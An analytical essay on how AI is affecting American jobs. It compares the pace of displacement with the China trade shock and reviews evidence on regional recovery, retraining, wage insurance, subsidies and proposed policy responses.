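Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. About 105 million American jobs ended in that time, at the usual rate of 30 million a year, so these layoffs were about 0.2% of the total.

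Firms seem to have adjusted mainly by freezing hiring and not refilling posts, which the count leaves out. The count could also be too high, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Another may cut staff to pay for AI, even if the AI does none of their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, thinks companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI, whether or not AI is replacing the workers.

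His firm's monthly figures also swing too much to be a good measure of displacement. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. Since AI did not become less capable over the summer, a few large announcements or a change in the reasons companies like to give would better explain the drop.

Goldman also models AI's net effect on jobs, including those that firms never filled, and in June it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the bank as saying in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", and describes an October memo on their spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Employment in the kinds of construction that build data centres has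 risen by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

### The pace compared with the China shock

Eleven thousand jobs a month sounds small for a country with about 160 million jobs. But the China shock was only somewhat faster on average:

| Estimate | Period | Average jobs per month |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs lost to Chinese imports (982,000) | 2000–2007 | 11,700 |
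| Jobs lost in all industries, including suppliers (1.98 million) | 1999–2011 | 13,800 |
| Goldman's model of AI's net effect | June 2026 | 11,000 |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI (208,000) | May 2023–October 2026 | 5,000 |
| All jobs that end in an ordinary year (30 million) | | 2,500,000 |

The methods behind these figures differ, so the first and third rows are similar partly by chance. Still, job losses at that pace ruined some factory towns.

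The China shock would have been hard to find in national data in 2003. American manufacturing was losing jobs quickly and unemployment was about 6%, but the recent recession and the end of the dot-com boom each seemed enough to explain this. Most of the growth in Chinese imports was still to come. By 2007 unemployment was below 5%, which would have looked like proof that workers had adjusted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson did not publish their comparison of commuting zones until 2013, six years after the main phase of the shock had ended.

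An unemployment rate of 4.0% is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless. Economists do have better tools this time, since payroll records let them follow age groups and occupations almost month by month. But AI's effects are harder to measure because AI is still improving, whereas China's share of the American market levelled off after about a decade. An average for AI's first four years may be a poor guide to the next four.

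### Fewer hires before more dismissals

Reduced hiring of young workers accounted for more than half of the factory jobs lost in exposed zones, and it now accounts for most of the gap in exposed office jobs.

The parallel is limited because factory closures also took work from people in their forties and fifties who had done it for decades, while AI has so far mostly spared experienced workers. A 22-year-old who can't become a programmer has lost less than a 50-year-old laid-off machinist and can still train for something else, as many students in Texas did after the China shock, though AI may leave fewer safe choices. But young newcomers eventually filled the new jobs in the factory regions, and they seem to be the first to lose opportunities to AI.

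### Is the loss concentrated in particular regions?

None of the studies discussed here finds that generative AI has caused job losses concentrated in particular regions. The Stanford, Canadian and Goldman studies compare ages, occupations or industries, not places. In the regional research that Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes, Manning and Aguirre examine which places are exposed to AI and which could adapt. Yueling Huang found lower employment in American areas that used more AI, but her data end in 2021. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, though results from one state can't show whether others did better.

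Even a good regional study might find little at this stage, because exposure to AI is spread evenly across regions. Suppose AI had cut employment by 0.5% in the average commuting zone, with losses elsewhere proportional to exposure. By EIG's ratios, the ten most exposed zones would have lost 0.6%. If the same loss had followed the geography of Chinese imports, the ten most exposed zones would have lost 2.9%. A researcher could hardly miss a 2.9% loss, but ordinary differences between local economies would hide one of 0.6%.

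The effects of missing hires are also hard to locate. If a firm in San Jose doesn't recruit a graduate from Dayton, nobody in San Jose becomes unemployed. The graduate stays in Dayton and may look for work there, so the loss could appear in a town with few jobs exposed to AI. If the firm instead ends a contract in India or the Philippines, that loss may not appear in American data at all.

Job losses from AI would be easier to see if a large office closed in a small town. Goldman finds weaker employment in customer service, so former factory towns that came to rely on call centres are sensible places to look first.

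### What could speed it up or slow it down

AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A beginner still has to check and send the replies that a chatbot drafts for customers, but has much less to do when an agent settles the whole complaint. Young workers have so far fared worst where people use AI to complete whole tasks rather than assist with them, so better agents could speed up displacement even if no more firms adopted AI. The payroll data end in June 2026 and mostly reflect the use of weaker tools than today's agents.

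Firms also need computing capacity to run these agents, and EIG expects a shortage of chips or electricity to slow displacement. Companies around the world are investing more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. This spending is meant to end the shortage, but it also gives companies a reason to cut payrolls now to pay for it.

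Slow organisational change has probably been the main limit on how much work AI has displaced so far. About 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, although that was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The share was much higher among French firms with at least 20 employees, 67% of which used generative AI at the start of 2026, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Yet only 31% of the users had seen any productivity gain, and 38% of firms said the main obstacle to using AI more was that they had no use for it. Firms that gain nothing from AI have little reason to replace workers with it. The surveyed firms expect larger gains and a moderate loss of jobs over the next three years.

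American firms did not have to reorganise for Chinese competition to affect them. A furniture maker in Hickory could lose its customers to a cheaper Chinese producer without changing anything itself. Established firms that are slow to use AI could also lose customers if new companies built around it, with far fewer staff, start to undercut them.

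## What helped regions recover from lost industry

Some cities lost much of their industry and still grew faster than the rest of their country. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) counts such cities in a sample of 1,993 from France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. It starts from the decade when each country's factory employment peaked, and defines the country's manufacturing hubs as the third of its cities with the largest share of jobs in factories. It counts a hub as recovered if its total employment grew at least as fast as the national average from that decade until 2010.

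By this test, 34% of the hubs recovered. The share was highest in Germany, at 47%, and lowest in the United States, at 17%. If a city's industrial past made no difference, about half of the hubs would have kept up with the average, so German hubs did about as well as other German cities.

Factory employment peaked in 1970 in the United States but in 1990 in Germany, so American hubs had twice as long to fall behind. That can't be the whole explanation, because factory employment also peaked in 1970 in Britain, where the share of hubs that recovered was close to the average for all six countries. A hub could also gain jobs and still fail the test for recovery if the rest of the country gained them faster.

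Cities with many graduates had grown no faster than other cities before factory employment peaked, but they pulled ahead once factory jobs began to disappear. Because graduates may move to cities that are already doing well, Gagliardi and her co-authors predicted each city's share of graduates from its driving distance to colleges that had opened at least 20 years before the peak. They left out Japan, which lacked the data.

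One extra percentage point of graduates among a city's workers at the peak made employment grow 2.95 percentage points faster per decade. Over 40 years, that would give a city more than 10% more jobs. But graduates made up only 4.3% of workers in the average city at the time, so one more point meant almost a quarter more graduates. Educated cities gained more jobs in services such as finance, research and education, although that estimate is imprecise. They did not keep noticeably more of their factory jobs. American hubs had particularly few graduates compared with the rest of the country, which explains part of their poor record.

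An old college educates a city's residents, but it also employs people and attracts students who spend money there. Some of the benefit attributed to graduates under the distance method may therefore come from the college itself.

### Teacher-training schools and asylums

A historical accident makes possible a better test of what a university does for a town. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, American states built insane asylums and normal schools, which trained teachers. *Do Universities Improve Local Economic Resilience?* (Howard, Weinstein and Yang, 2022) shows that politicians wanted similar sites for both, with ample land, attractive scenery and good access to towns. Towns competed for both. When Kankakee, Illinois, won an asylum in 1877, its residents celebrated with a bonfire and a band. Oklahoma chose sites for 11 state institutions in one year, which gave politicians many chances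 to trade one for another.

Normal schools and asylums were about the same size in the early 20th century. The asylums stayed small, but most normal schools grew into regional public universities, and their enrolment rose from about 2% of the county's population in 1934 to well over 10% by 1970. So when factories began to close, some counties had a university largely because their politicians had won a normal school instead of an asylum several generations earlier.

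The researchers compared more than 200 counties that had received normal schools with nearly 130 that had received asylums. In simplified form, the comparison is

$$\Delta E_c = \alpha + \beta m_c + \delta N_c + \gamma\,(m_c \times N_c)$$

Here Δ*E* is employment growth in county *c*, *m* is the initial share of its jobs in manufacturing, and *N* is 1 for a normal-school county and 0 for an asylum county. β is the harm from depending on factories, and γ is how much of that harm a university prevents. Suppose an asylum county with a manufacturing share ten percentage points higher than another's loses 5% more of its jobs. If γ exactly cancels β, the same difference between two normal-school counties leads to no extra job loss.

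In the study, universities offset nearly all of the extra job losses and nearly all of the losses of population and earnings. They also protected counties when mining declined in the 1980s and during recessions.

This is good evidence that the universities caused the difference, because the counties had not chosen them with deindustrialisation in mind. The comparison assumes that an asylum neither helped nor harmed a county's later recovery, which is plausible for an institution that stayed small.

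It is less clear how the universities protected their counties. Their own spending held up when local factories closed, which directly accounts for about 15% of the protection. The true share is probably larger, because the figure leaves out spending by students and on university construction. Much of the protection was in local services, perhaps because students and staff kept shops and restaurants open. The counties also had more graduates, but the researchers could not isolate their effect as cleanly.

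EIG's *How to Fortify Your Town Against Shocks* cites both studies and calls it "beyond dispute" that an educated population helps places recover. That goes too far, because Howard and colleagues themselves mention a 2007 study by Feyrer, Sacerdote and Stern that did not find that Rust Belt counties with more graduates were more resilient.

### Austin, Detroit and Youngstown

Austin, Raleigh, San Jose and Portland, Maine, each lost at least a third of their factory jobs between 2000 and 2010 but still prospered. Austin still has 14% fewer factory jobs than in 2000, but its total employment has doubled. All four are among the most educated 15% of commuting zones. Austin and Raleigh are also state capitals with large universities, so public payrolls helped steady their economies. Dayton lost similar factories but had few graduates to begin with, and both their number and their pay fell.

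*Universities and the Rise of Services* contrasts Pittsburgh, which has Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, with Detroit, which has no comparable institutions. Detroit has been losing people for half a century, and about a third of its residents live in poverty. But Detroit has Wayne State, a large public research university, and the University of Michigan is less than an hour's drive away. Youngstown has a public university too. The protection that Howard and his co-authors measured is an average over many counties, and a university may be too small to make up for the loss of most of a city's industry.

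A rise in employment also doesn't show that former factory workers recovered, since newcomers took most of the new jobs in the places exposed to Chinese imports. A university may do more for the workers' children. *Universities and Mobility* uses the same comparison of schools and asylums to study local people, and concludes that distance from a university still affects college attendance and upward mobility.

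### Would a university still protect a town from AI?

Education and health care now provide nearly 18% of American jobs, up from about 5% in 1950 (Baker-Smith and Schwabish, 2026, *How Universities and Hospital Systems Affect Local Economies*). Many towns therefore depend on a university or hospital as they once did on a factory.

The main argument that universities will still help is that their income is less dependent on the local economy. Part of it comes from the state, and students arrive every autumn whether or not local firms are hiring. Enrolment usually grows in bad times, because young people who can't find work stay in education. If AI makes it hard for beginners to get office jobs, some of them may stay in education too.

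But Howard and colleagues studied manufacturing decline, mining decline and recessions, which did not directly harm universities, and they warn that their results do not apply to shocks that do. AI could be such a shock, because students pay for a degree partly to get the kind of work that AI can now do. If graduates' pay falls for long enough, fewer people will enrol. In a county of 100,000 people with 10,000 students, losing a quarter of the students would mean 2,500 fewer people renting rooms and buying meals there, and the university would also cut staff.

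Many college towns are in Chakravorti's "Wired Belt" and employ many clerks who would find it hard to adapt. States funded about a quarter of less selective public universities' spending in 2013, so these universities would also suffer if states collected less tax from office workers. Universities were already losing students before AI became a concern, because there are fewer young people. Greg Howard told Higher Ed Dive that local economies would probably suffer if regional public colleges declined or closed.

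A university's income is likely to protect a town for a few years, but less likely to do so if AI permanently reduces the value of a degree. A university that mainly trains nurses and schoolteachers should keep its students longer than one that mainly trains programmers and accountants.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Universities mainly help places, but Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help individual workers. It paid for laid-off workers to retrain and gave them an income while they studied. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes how governments repeatedly cut back the programme and then revived it. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. They approved 81% of applications in 1980, then fewer than 15% in each of the next two years, after Ronald Reagan took office.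 The programme lapsed in 2022.

Evaluations of the programme disagree, and retraining in general has a mixed record:

| Policy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, four-year study by Mathematica (2012) | Net cost to society of $53,802 per participant |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman (2018) | $50,000 more in earnings over ten years |
| Wage insurance for workers over 50, Hyman, Kovak and Leive | $18,000 more in earnings over four years |
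| Average of 56 randomised studies of job training | $800 more a year |
| The best training for particular industries | $5,000 to $10,000 more a year |

Mathematica, a research firm, compared participants with other unemployed people. After four years, the participants earned about as much as the others, but they had lost income while they trained. Four years is a short time to make up the income lost during a long course, and this period included the recession after 2008.

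The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison, using the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others from the same industry. If two similar plants closed, one might get a lenient investigator and the other a strict one, so the workers' chances of retraining depended partly on luck. Those who trained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied but earned far more later. They were also more likely to change industry and move to a stronger labour market, which helped them but not the towns they left.

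The gains faded over time in states where training was short, so Hyman's result supports long courses more than it supports courses of a few weeks.

The programme also missed many people. Fewer than 50,000 a year started training, and until 2009 the programme excluded service workers, such as the staff of a shop that closed after the local factory did. Leibenluft makes the coverage look worse than it was by comparing as many as 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports over about 12 years with the average of about 130,000 workers covered each year between 2004 and 2006. At that rate, the programme would have covered roughly 1.6 million people over the 12 years, though some of them had lost jobs to imports from other countries.

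Even so, helping workers seems to have softened the political reaction. Leibenluft cites research finding that the governing party lost more votes because of job losses from foreign competition in places where officials had turned down more of the workers who applied for help. Places where officials had approved more of the applicants later made fewer requests for protection from imports.

### If AI lowers the value of new skills

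A laid-off machinist who trained as a bookkeeper in 2005 could expect to use those skills for years, but someone who starts the same course now might find that software does most of the work by the time she finishes. The better-paid jobs that people without degrees usually move into are at risk too. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) finds that almost half of the routes to better-paid jobs from "gateway" jobs, where these workers build skills, are highly exposed to AI.

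The 56 randomised studies come from a review that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026. Work Shift, a newsletter on jobs and education, reports that the average programme raised employment by about two percentage points and cost around $13,000 per person. At $800 a year, the extra earnings would take more than 16 years to match the cost.

Some programmes that train people for particular local industries did much better. They screened applicants carefully and let employers help decide what to teach. But attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relations with employers take years to build. The trainees were mostly young people and people on low incomes, so the studies are a poor guide to what would help a laid-off lawyer. The review concludes that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes, and that current programmes probably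 could not "meet the moment".

Wage insurance depends less on predicting which skills will last. If a worker who earned $45,000 takes a new job at $35,000, the government pays part of the difference for a limited time. Hyman and two co-authors compared American workers just above and just below 50, the age at which they became eligible. Those who qualified were 8% to 17% more likely to be employed during the next two years, but the effect on employment then faded. The researchers estimate that the policy paid for itself, because people who found work sooner paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits.

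Wage insurance mainly helps individual workers, but it may also help a town by keeping former factory workers in jobs and spending locally. The American scheme paid at most $10,000, which would do little for a programmer whose salary falls from $130,000 to $70,000. It also works only if a lower-paid job is available. If AI left many office workers competing for the same few jobs, the insurance might mostly affect which of them were hired.

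### Tariffs, subsidies and regional visas

Tariffs are meant to help places and people by keeping factories open. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), Autor and three co-authors found that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had no detectable effect on employment in the industries they protected. Retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming, and government payments to farmers offset only part of the harm. Tariffs would do even less for an accountant whose employer replaces her with American software, because they apply only to imports.

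Governments can also pay employers to create jobs in weak regions. In Econofact's *Can Distressed Places be Revived?* (2026), the economist Tim Bartik argues that this is not a zero-sum game, contrary to the common objection that it only moves jobs from one place to another. Suppose a subsidy moves 100 jobs from Austin to Dayton. If 40 of the people hired in Dayton would otherwise be out of work, compared with 20 in Austin, then 20 more people in the country have work, even though the subsidy adds no vacancies.

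British regional subsidies offer some of the best evidence that this kind of policy can create jobs. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues found in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019) that raising the maximum investment subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. All of the gain was at small firms, as large companies took the money without expanding.

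The United States has rarely provided large-scale aid to regions hurt by trade. A programme for counties that lost jobs to the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out. Leibenluft thinks more recent regional programmes are promising but too small.

Subsidies for AI data centres are unlikely to replace a lost industry, because the centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio could cost up to $500 billion, and the company expects it to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. That is up to $200 million for each permanent job. Gagliardi and colleagues suggest investing in local colleges instead of buildings and machines, which is sensible if graduates remain in demand.

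The European Union's Talent Booster Mechanism is meant to help regions keep and attract educated people. The European Commission says 21 of the 82 regions in or at risk of the talent development trap have received direct help. Alentejo, in Portugal, got a plan for health care, farming skills and remote work, and an "observatory" to track its workforce. The Commission's examples of good practice include a scheme in Castilla y León, Spain, that turns empty schools and doctors' houses into cheap homes for young people, and one in Aragon that helped young professionals return from abroad.

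The results listed by the Commission include 20 examples of good practice and an online library of more than 500 documents. These figures don't show whether any graduates stayed or came back. Cheap homes and working clinics would help residents whatever AI does to their jobs, but plans to attract remote workers are riskier because AI can do much of the work people do remotely.

EIG proposes "Heartland Visas", which would bring skilled immigrants to struggling regions. The United States has not tried them at the scale EIG proposes, so there is no effect to measure. They would mainly help places, by adding people who might start firms and hire others. That is plausible, because Italian towns had fewer new firms after young people emigrated. But Dayton's employers seemed to want fewer graduates, so an immigrant who needed a job might struggle to find one there. The visas would probably work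 best for doctors and people who want to start a business. EIG expects remote work to make the visas more practical, though a programmer working remotely from Dayton for a San Jose firm is as exposed to AI as one living in San Jose.

### Proposals for job losses from AI

Policy researchers disagree about how widely to spread help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (August 2026) argues that AI's effects will be uneven and calls for targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping intervention. Leibenluft would instead improve support for everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, and add help for the people AI harms most.

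Leibenluft has the better argument on laid-off workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance often took months or years to reach people because officials first had to decide whether imports had caused a layoff. Proving that AI caused one would be even harder, especially when companies have reasons to blame AI or avoid mentioning it. It would be odd to give an accountant replaced by AI more generous help than a cleaner who lost her job the same week for another reason. Where the government targets help, Leibenluft suggests making people in high-risk occupations eligible automatically. The 6.1 million exposed workers whom Manning and colleagues consider least able to adapt, mostly clerks and secretaries, would be an obvious group to start with.

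Neither approach does much for graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no layoff to report and no previous wage to insure. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser on the US government's semiconductor programme, therefore proposes a separate policy for people starting their careers. She points to France, where a large subsidy for each apprentice helped more than double their number to 1 million in five years. Lipson admits that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that training alone can't make up for a lack of entry-level jobs.

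Others, including Jick and Usher, also want to act before the damage is clear. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI doesn't justify failing to help workers now. Better unemployment insurance or apprenticeships would be useful even if AI displaced few people, so the case for waiting is weaker than usual.

The think tank Third Way wants federal wage insurance and better unemployment insurance, The Hill reports. Anthropic also supports wage insurance, along with training grants and looser rules on who may enter licensed occupations, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Anthropic proposes these measures for a milder rise in unemployment, but it also expects AI to act as a "general substitute" for labour. If that happens, helping people move to other jobs will not be enough. Robert Litan proposes his own scheme,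 with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

Some proposals try to prevent job losses instead of making up for them. In a paper for Brookings (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that firms and AI developers invest too little in AI that makes workers more capable. To correct this, they suggest changes to taxes, competition policy and public spending on health and education. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) recommends that firms decide in advance how they will use the time AI saves, so that they don't cut staff by default. A firm under pressure from cheaper rivals has little reason to follow that advice unless laws or taxes make it worthwhile.

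Gina Raimondo, writing in DT Next, proposes a bargain in which employers share their hiring plans as those plans change, and the government pays for training and a safety net. Early information would be valuable because employers know about a hiring freeze long before it shows up in unemployment figures.

Most of these proposals aim to help workers wherever they live. That suits job losses spread thinly across the country, because a laid-off accountant can still find another employer nearby. But if a small town loses its one large office, wage insurance will help only those who find another job within reach, and the town will also need a new employer.
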